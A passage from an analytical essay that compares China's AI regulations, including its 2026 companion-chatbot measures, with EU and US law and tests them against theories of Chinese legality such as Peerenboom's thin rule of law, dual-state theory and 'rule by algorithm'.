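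Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes providers' duties article by article. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They may not design a service with the goal of replacing real social contact, or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions. If a user shows signs of being suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Both adults and children get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must end the conversation without trying to prolong it. Providers need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from chats, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

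Article 8 of the same measures contains the familiar political prohibitions, including bans on content that violates core socialist values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Companion apps must therefore also follow the official version of history. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* covers the December 2025 draft, which would have required training data to reflect both socialist values and traditional Chinese culture, but the final Article 11 keeps only the socialist values.

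### How officials and scholars in China explain the rules

*Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in March 2022, makes the official case for the first of these rules. It gives four principles: combining ethics with the rule of law, sharing governance among state, companies and citizens, regulating by level of risk, and giving security and development equal weight. It defends the ethical clauses as deliberate, arguing that law has to rely partly on ethics while technology changes quickly and the legal order for it is still taking shape.

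That is a serious reason for open-ended clauses, and European legislators have faced the same problem. But such clauses are less clear, since a company can more easily check whether it has met a deadline than whether it has met a requirement for "positive energy". The commentary justifies algorithm filing by the national security risk of services that can sway opinion, and concedes that the filing system needs refinement. It presents the rules as part of building "China under the Rule of Law", but none of its four principles concerns limits on the regulator.

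Two groups of Chinese scholars have drafted AI laws that would have put the main duties in a statute and eased the doubts about the CAC's authority if the legislature had adopted either one. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, released a draft in March 2024.

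More recent writing accepts the aims of the rules and criticises their execution. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, support the companion measures but find the definitions loose, the regulated parties unclear and the grouping of vulnerable users too crude. They would separate direct from indirect providers and consider users' mental condition as well as their age. In Guo (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, the law dean Chen Liang welcomes the measures as a push away from maximum immersion towards healthier products, while Fan Kefeng of a national standards institute asks for more detailed supervision. Dong and Wang do not challenge the political system, and their complaints about definitions are in substance about the thin rule of law.

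### Statist Socialist or Communitarian?

The protective clauses do little to show which type of rule of law the regulations fit, because Liberals, Communitarians and Statist Socialists can all oppose abusive pricing or chatbots that manipulate teenagers. The clauses on opinion are better evidence. A Neo-Authoritarian government would restrict criticism, but Article 11 goes further by making companies promote approved views where most people will see them. This matches the preference for unity of thought that Peerenboom attributed to Statist Socialists. The legal form of the users' rights is also close to the Statist Socialist view of rights as grants from the state, since ministries granted many of them by departmental rule and could withdraw them the same way.

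The Communitarian type fits best where the rules protect character and relationships. A two-hour reminder puts social health ahead of an adult's choice to keep talking, and the duties towards older people have a similar basis. But Peerenboom's Communitarians also expect multiparty elections, at least eventually, through which citizens could replace the leaders who set the moral agenda. Communitarians would therefore welcome much of what the AI rules contain, but the political order in which the rules operate is Statist Socialist.

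Chen and Xu argue in *State, Society, and Market* that foreign scholars overemphasize the state, attributing every Chinese measure to the regime's wish to survive and ignoring whatever does not fit. Their first example is the protection of minors. China's anti-addiction system began with online games in 2005 and grew because parents wanted it. In 2021 ByteDance limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The draft generative AI measures required providers to prevent addiction among all users, but the final version covers only minors.

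Their second case is content that is "undesirable" but legal, such as gore, vulgarity and misleading headlines. In February 2024 a video blogger with millions of followers said that a restaurant worker in Paris had handed her the lost homework of a Chinese schoolboy. Journalists and internet users searched for the boy and found that she had invented him. The police penalised her for spreading rumours, and the major platforms banned her permanently, which cost her an estimated 20 to 100 million yuan a year. Chen and Xu argue that the platforms went further than the law required because advertisers and the public dislike fakery, not for political reasons.

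This evidence shows that Chinese content rules address more than dissent. It matters less for how the rules fit Peerenboom's types, which depend on who has the final say as well as where a demand comes from. Parents and the Party agree about gaming addiction, so that case cannot show whose view prevails when they disagree. Chen and Xu leave politically sensitive areas for separate study.

### Rights against companies, powers for the state

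In *Authoritarian Privacy*, the legal scholar Mark Jia argues that China's autocratic government gave people data protection rights mainly because of public anger. Data thieves, careless local governments and powerful companies had left ordinary people exposed, and Party bodies began to describe privacy violations as a source of instability. Jia accepts three common explanations as partly right, namely that such laws build trust in the digital economy, extend China's influence abroad and keep data secure.

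By punishing these offenders, the central leadership presents itself as the guardian of citizens' privacy, which improves its reputation and draws attention away from its own surveillance. In Jia's view, China's leaders passed privacy laws to maintain the surveillance state. The laws therefore contain wide exceptions for the state. A Shandong court refused to make a pharmacy delete a customer's data because local pandemic rules required the pharmacy to keep it. The Beijing High People's Court sided with a residents' committee, reasoning that the Civil Code imposes no liability for processing data to safeguard the public interest.

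Much of this carries over to the AI rules. Jia traces the 2021 data protection law's ban on automated price discrimination to complaints that shopping and travel apps overcharged loyal customers. Article 21 of the recommendation provisions addresses the same grievance. In 2019 the industry ministry ordered changes at Zao, a face-swapping app that had caused an outcry, and the deep synthesis provisions later addressed consent from people whose faces such apps use. The duties also fall almost entirely on companies. Officials must keep secrets they learn during inspections confidential, but the three AI rules do not regulate police use of facial recognition or a ministry's internal use of a language model.

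Jia's account fits other parts of the rules less well. Popular anger does not explain why companies must promote mainstream values or file algorithms that can sway opinion, and the CAC's commentary gives national security as the reason for filing. A single clause can also serve both protection and control. Companion apps must collect users' ages and emergency contacts to safeguard vulnerable people. They may not share chat records with third parties without consent, unless the law provides otherwise.

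### The European Union

The EU AI Act also has a political morality. Article 1 commits it to health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, alongside innovation and the internal market. These values limit what AI systems may do to people, but the Act does not oblige a chatbot to promote them in conversation.

The clearest contrast is that the AI Act binds public authorities as well as companies. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and requires a court or independent authority to approve most such uses in advance. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use many high-risk systems. Yet Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, so a European intelligence service may be exempt from duties that bind the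 police.

European courts can still review such agencies under other law. The EU's Data Retention Directive required telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls for possible use by the authorities. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive because it interfered too much with privacy. No Chinese court can strike down a national surveillance law.

The gap is smaller for someone with a grievance against a company. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk decisions, gives them a right to an explanation, but it creates no right to compensation. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Europeans rely on data protection and consumer law for most of their claims, much as Chinese users rely on the Civil Code.

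The Chinese rules are stricter than EU law on some points. EU law requires only the very largest platforms to offer users a feed without profiling, whereas Article 17 of the recommendation provisions applies to every provider. China also prohibits traders from personalising prices unreasonably, while the EU requires them to disclose that a price has been personalised.

European law has also been unstable. The AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, including those that allocate tasks to workers, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies that had prepared on time bore costs that their slower competitors avoided. By then, China's protection for such workers had been in force for more than four years. Stability is one of Peerenboom's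 elements of thin rule of law, and the EU did badly on it here, although its legislature made the change openly.

### American limits on control of speech

In the United States, the First Amendment would rule out most of the Chinese value clauses. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that officials may not force schoolchildren to salute the flag, since no official may prescribe what is orthodox in politics. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority reasoned that a platform's curating of its feed is expression, and that government may not intervene merely to achieve a better balance of views. A federal duty to fill trending lists with mainstream values would fail under either ruling.

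The First Amendment binds government and gives users no rights against a platform. It can also obstruct laws that would protect them, since companies use it to challenge regulation. No federal statute gives Americans a general right to turn off recommendations. States have moved faster on AI companions, and Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes China as the latest of several jurisdictions to act. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires reminders every three hours for known minors. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue the operator, which the Chinese measures do not.

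### Comparing practice with practice

A defender of the Chinese system could reasonably object that such comparisons set Chinese practice against liberal ideals. It would be unfair, for example, to compare the DiDi investigation with Article 1 of the AI Act. Jia notes that democracies also have a poor record on privacy when national security is at stake. For years the US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret interpretation of the law, which clearly violated the thin requirement that laws be public. The Supreme Court also accepted a national security case for speech-related regulation in January 2025, when it upheld the statute requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

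It is therefore fairer to compare what happened after each state overstepped. In the United States, a contractor leaked the bulk collection programme in 2013 and newspapers published the details. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it that year. The correction came late and depended on a leak for which the government still wanted to prosecute the contractor.

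China has also corrected local rules that infringed privacy. Regulations in Gansu and Inner Mongolia allowed traffic police to search drivers' phone records after an accident. In 2019 a commission of the national legislature found that they violated "the freedom and privacy of correspondence", a phrase from the constitution, and the local legislatures removed them. Jia presents this as central authorities disciplining the provinces on an issue that had angered motorists. He says China is no closer to judicial review under its constitution, so a citizen could not use the same argument in court against a national surveillance law.

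## Other ways scholars describe Chinese law, and what they say of AI

No published study appears to apply the words "thin" and "thick" to China's AI rules. The closest uses concern the social credit system, a collection of national and local programmes under a 2014 State Council plan. These programmes record whether people, companies and public bodies meet their obligations, then reward or punish them.

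Von Blomberg (2018), in *The Social Credit System and China's Rule of Law*, found that the system conflicts with Peerenboom's thin rule of law. No national law defined "trustworthiness", procedures were opaque, and agencies imposed penalties that no statute provided for. By early 2017 they had banned 6.15 million people from buying plane tickets. She concluded that the system could fit a thin rule of law only if one redefined law itself by loosening Fuller's requirement that it be public, prospective, clear and stable. She also doubted that, without an independent outside body, a second credit system could supervise the officials who ran the first.

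Chen, Lin and Liu define thin and thick in a footnote of *Rule of Trust* (2018), but argue in other terms that a "rule of trust" is undermining the rule of law. Henan Province, for example, treated people as trust-breakers for turning down a university place after passing the entrance exam, although this broke no law. A memorandum signed by 44 institutions, including several Party bodies, could bar people who ignored a court judgment from flights and from sending their children to expensive private schools. The objection that "trust" is too vague is thin in Peerenboom's sense, while the objection that the penalties are disproportionate depends more on a view of rights.

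Neither work is about AI regulation, and Chen and colleagues stressed in 2018 that the social credit system did not yet use AI or automated decisions. By von Blomberg's standard, the three AI rules do better than social credit did then, because the regulators published the duties and either set penalties or named other laws that supply them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the individual's recourse under the Chinese regime "thin", but only in the everyday sense of weak.

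### Towards law or away from it?

Peerenboom forecast that China was moving towards a thin rule of law, but in 2011 Carl Minzner made a well-known argument to the contrary, that China had turned against law. As Albert Chen summarises it, rising numbers of petitions and protests in the 2000s alarmed the leadership, which pressed courts to mediate civil disputes instead of deciding them by legal rules, and to avoid judgments that would anger litigants or the public. Targets and incentives for judges backed up the policy. Minzner accepted that lawmaking continued and that imported legal models did not always suit rural China.

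Chen replied that mediation and deference to popular feeling date from the Party's revolutionary years, so the change was a shift in emphasis that could be reversed. He also cited laws on administrative licensing (2003) and administrative coercion (2011), which limited what agencies could do, and a 2012 revision of the Criminal Procedure Law, which introduced the exclusion of illegally obtained evidence. These statutes are good evidence about legislation, but Minzner's case rested mainly on how judges behaved, and a judge with a mediation target has a reason to pressure someone who would have won at trial to settle.

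Taisu Zhang and Tom Ginsburg, in *China's Turn Toward Law* (2019), argued that China had moved sharply towards law under Xi Jinping. Courts had gained more financial independence from local governments, wider jurisdiction over administrative disputes and stronger enforcement powers. Their boldest evidence was the 2018 constitutional amendment that removed presidential term limits. They argued that Xi would hardly have accepted the political damage of an amendment if the constitution had carried no authority, though many commentators took the change as a sign of contempt for rules. In their view, the turn happened because a leader who centralises power needs law to control distant officials, and because championing law gains him support among citizens who have come to value it.

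Zhang and Ginsburg called this legality rather than the rule of law. Legality means that officials enforce the written law more rigorously and give it more political respect. The rule of law would require law to constrain political power at every level, and they thought it implausible that law meaningfully constrained Xi or the Party leadership. Peerenboom's thin conception includes both regular enforcement and meaningful restraints on state actors, so a country could improve on most of his ten elements while its leaders remained above the law. Zhang and Ginsburg still objected to describing the change as mere rule by law. They argued that much of the demand for law came from the public and that in the long run it might impose political limits on the Party.

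If they are right, the central authorities will put their control of AI into legal rules and use those rules to discipline companies and lower officials, while keeping their own discretion. The 2023 amendment that let bodies "prescribed by law" issue departmental rules fits this expectation, as does the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law. The CAC's nationwide campaign of 2026 is closer to what Minzner described. He advised scholars to study propaganda and the personnel system as well as statutes. The targets set for officials may explain a sudden burst of enforcement better than the text of the rules.

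### Order instead of law

Donald Clarke questions the assumption behind this dispute. In *Order and Law in China* (2022), he argues that China has been building a system to maintain order and the Party's political primacy, not to deliver justice. Scholars who start from the rule of law explain each departure from legality as immaturity, a mistake or an aberration, whereas Clarke wants a theory in which such departures are normal. He finds the term "rule by law" unhelpful because it conveys little more than that a country falls short of the rule of law.

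Clarke had raised the problem in a 2003 essay, which Chen discusses at length. Clarke wrote that an oak tree without bark is missing something, while a telephone pole is not. Likewise, Chinese judges "lack" independence only if one assumes that they are meant to become Western-style judges. He also suggested that in China the power to enforce a rule may matter more than the legal authority to make it. On that view, the doubts about the CAC's rulemaking authority are unimportant, since companies comply because the CAC can have their apps removed, whatever the gaps in its mandate.

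Chen objects that people in China do regard these institutions as courts, and that many want them to be more independent. He adds that the Legislation Law is an attempt to define who may make which rules, which is hard to reconcile with Clarke's suggestion. The history of the AI rules gives Chen some support. In 2023 the legislature extended rulemaking power to new kinds of bodies, which it would have had little reason to do if only the power to enforce mattered.

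Clarke's theory is still a useful reason to interpret evidence cautiously. *High Theory in Chinese Law*, Jia's comparison of such theories, gives the example of rising caseloads, which scholars had often cited as a sign of growing legality. If courts exist to keep order, the figures may show only that more people are bringing grievances to them. The thousands of entries in the CAC's algorithm registry should be read with the same caution, because they show that companies obey the CAC but not that anything constrains the agency.

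The legal scholar Xin He, whom Jia also discusses, objects that many departures from law have nothing to do with stability. Local governments, for instance, experimented with land auctions to help the economy. Similarly, a concern for order does not explain why regulators softened the draft measures on generative AI or why Shenzhen pays companies to register algorithms. Xin He argues instead that the Party uses whatever mix of legal and extra-legal tools suits its rule. This explains the leniency, but it would have explained a crackdown equally well. Jia raises the same worry about any theory that rests only on the Party's wish to stay in power.

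### The dual state, tested on the AI rules

The German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel described Nazi Germany as a dual state, made up of a normative state, in which officials and courts followed established rules, and a prerogative state, in which decisions were based on political expediency. When the two conflicted, the prerogative state prevailed. Jia recounts how Hualing Fu and Eva Pils have applied this idea to China. Fu emphasises that an increasingly professional legal system has developed alongside the extra-legal one, that the two depend on each other, and that the boundary between them is porous. Pils emphasises the persecution of rights lawyers and ethnic minorities. She thinks a state that submits to law only on its own terms has rejected the rule of law.

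Dual-state theory identifies where a legal system fails, which the thin test's grade does not show. Fu and Pils were writing about the legal system as a whole, so applying their theory to AI is an inference. If the theory holds for AI regulation, the consumer and labour clauses should work as ordinary law, with definite duties, regular penalties and access to a court, while officials would handle political content at their own discretion.

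The texts divide less neatly than the theory suggests. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the recommendation provisions mix content duties with protections for users and gig workers. Article 8 of the 2026 companion measures puts state security and user protection in a single list of seven prohibitions, according to a commentary from the European Chinese Law Research Hub. The requirement for an off switch for recommendations, which carries its own fine, fits the theory, but the clauses on prices and work scheduling are almost as loosely worded as those on "positive energy".

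The theory has more support in practice. Courts have applied ordinary civil law to a copied voice and to a chatbot's false statement, while officials blocked ChatGPT on Chinese platforms before any rule on generative AI existed. The filing system is harder to classify, because it exists largely to control political risk yet runs as a regular procedure. Seppänen calls Fraenkel's concept of the dual state incoherent because even the prerogative half sometimes operates under formal rules. In China's AI regulation, officials mostly exercise political control through routine administration. They seem to abandon the routine when the stakes are high, as they did with DiDi, whose business had little to do with political speech.

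The consumer and labour clauses raise a different problem. If the generative AI measures mainly serve the industry, as Angela Zhang argues, officials neglect ordinary protections for economic reasons unrelated to dissent. Zhang links this priority to the economic slump that began in early 2023, after a harsh crackdown on technology companies had damaged confidence. Jia sees a general gap here, because leaders sometimes shield favoured entrepreneurs from national law and judges sometimes ignore the law to satisfy litigants, and neither practice fits easily into a normative or a prerogative state.

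Two other theories in Jia's survey fit these facts better. Mayling Birney's "rule of mandates" holds that officials rank their instructions and adjust the law when it conflicts with a higher priority. It implies that officials will enforce the clause on delivery workers against platforms only when the leadership gives labour higher priority. Ling Li proposes a different duality, in which Party rules govern the party-state and state law governs society. That would explain why the AI rules bind companies so much more than officials. It also suggests looking for limits on the CAC in Party discipline rather than in the courts.

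### One concept or several?

Jia calls a theory monist if it explains a whole legal system with one idea, as thin rule of law, rule by law and order maintenance do. Theories with several parts, such as the dual state, are pluralist. Monist theories tend to be easier to test and to prompt more research, because a single body of contrary evidence can count against them. Pluralist theories usually explain more of the facts but can become impossible to refute. Kathryn Hendley, for example, adds a "messy middle" between the normative and prerogative states. Any lawful act is then evidence of the normative state, any lawless act is evidence of the prerogative state, and everything else fits in the middle. Since compliance with law is uneven everywhere, nearly every country would qualify as a dual state.

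Jia thinks the field benefits from having both kinds of theory, although the evidence he collects poses problems for the monist ones. Chinese courts routinely depart from legal requirements even in traffic disputes, which counts against theories of legality. China has also enacted a civil code and reduced local control over court budgets, reforms that a theory of order maintenance explains less well.

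Peerenboom's thin conception withstands this criticism better as a checklist than as an explanation. With ten separate elements, an observer can record that the filing rules are public but unclear without looking for one cause behind both facts. His forecast is more vulnerable to the criticism because it treats the legal system as a single thing moving in one direction. Dual-state theory needs more precise predictions. It might predict, for example, that a company fined for unfair pricing receives reasons and can sue, while a company punished over political content cannot, though nobody outside the CAC can yet check this.

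### Rule by algorithm

All these theories concern how a state uses or evades law, but Miao, in *Rule by Algorithm* (2025), asks whether law is still the main instrument through which China governs. One of her two cases is the pandemic health code, a colour on a person's phone that determined whether they could use public transport, enter a hospital or move between neighbourhoods. An algorithm assigned the colour using data and logic that the person could not see, and no officer or court made a decision that the person could appeal. Her other case, social credit, is meant to last. Businesses with good records in local schemes get faster approvals, and those with poor records may lose access to government contracts.

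Miao argues that algorithms give authoritarian rulers three advantages over law:

- **Control of officials.** People who apply a law may resist or reinterpret it, whereas an algorithm carries the centre's instructions into every locality.
- **Finer control of the public.** Law mostly permits, forbids or requires, but an algorithm can adjust rewards and restrictions in real time.
- **An appearance of neutrality.** People recognise a travel ban as a political act and may challenge it, while a red code looks like science.

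In her account, algorithms supplement law in routine matters and bypass it in politically sensitive ones, so law remains in force but matters less.

The evidence on control of officials is mixed. In June 2022, people who had planned to join a protest by bank depositors in Zhengzhou found that their health codes had turned red, which barred them from public transport. Thornton reports that 1,317 depositors complained of irregular changes, and takes these as confirmation that local authorities could use the system against dissent. The episode confirms Miao's fear that a code can remove a basic freedom without any legal process. It also suggests that the algorithm gave local officials a quicker way to use their discretion instead of eliminating it.

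Other research suggests the systems are less automatic than Miao's account implies. Chuncheng Liu found that errors, breakdowns and exclusions frequently disrupted the health code, and that keeping it running took intensive and mostly invisible work. Zuo (2024) argues that automated enforcement in social credit works at scale only if people keep adjusting the code to fit laws and social norms, so that code complements law. *Automating Governance in China* describes some social credit functions as little more than traditional data entry. These findings weaken the claim that algorithms carry out orders uniformly. They matter less to a person at a station with a red code, who cannot appeal, whether the cause is a policy, an error or an official's grudge.

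Pi and colleagues list service providers as the targets of the three AI rules, so the rules probably do not cover a city government that assigns health codes. They could therefore do well on the thin test while officials used unregulated algorithms to restrict people's movements. One can still apply Peerenboom's elements to the health code, which, on Miao's description, would do badly on publicity and fair procedure. But Peerenboom's framework assesses the quality of a country's law, not how much of its governing happens through law.

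### A similar danger in Europe

Miao thinks democracies face a related problem, and Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, makes that case for Europe. She studies public bodies that use algorithms to apply the law, for example to allocate welfare benefits or assess asylum claims. Turning a statute into code means choosing among readings of it, so the people who design the system gain power over what the law means in practice. Efficiency tends to take priority over rights, and officials lose the discretion to soften a harsh rule in an unusual case. Courts and legislatures struggle to see how the system works, and an administrator can change its settings for everyone within moments.

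This can happen without bad intentions. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their benefits. Smuha argues that the policy was already rigid and that the careless use of algorithms spread the injustice further. A government can also do it on purpose, and she cites Hungary's plan to monitor Pride gatherings with facial recognition. She considers EU law, including the AI Act, inadequate to the threat.

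Smuha uses "rule by law" more broadly than Peerenboom, to cover any government, whatever its motives, that applies law so rigidly or carelessly that it no longer protects people. Under Peerenboom's definition, the Dutch affair was a grave failure within a rule-of-law system, because the law was still meant to bind the tax authorities and other institutions could hold them to it. A parliamentary inquiry condemned their conduct, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.
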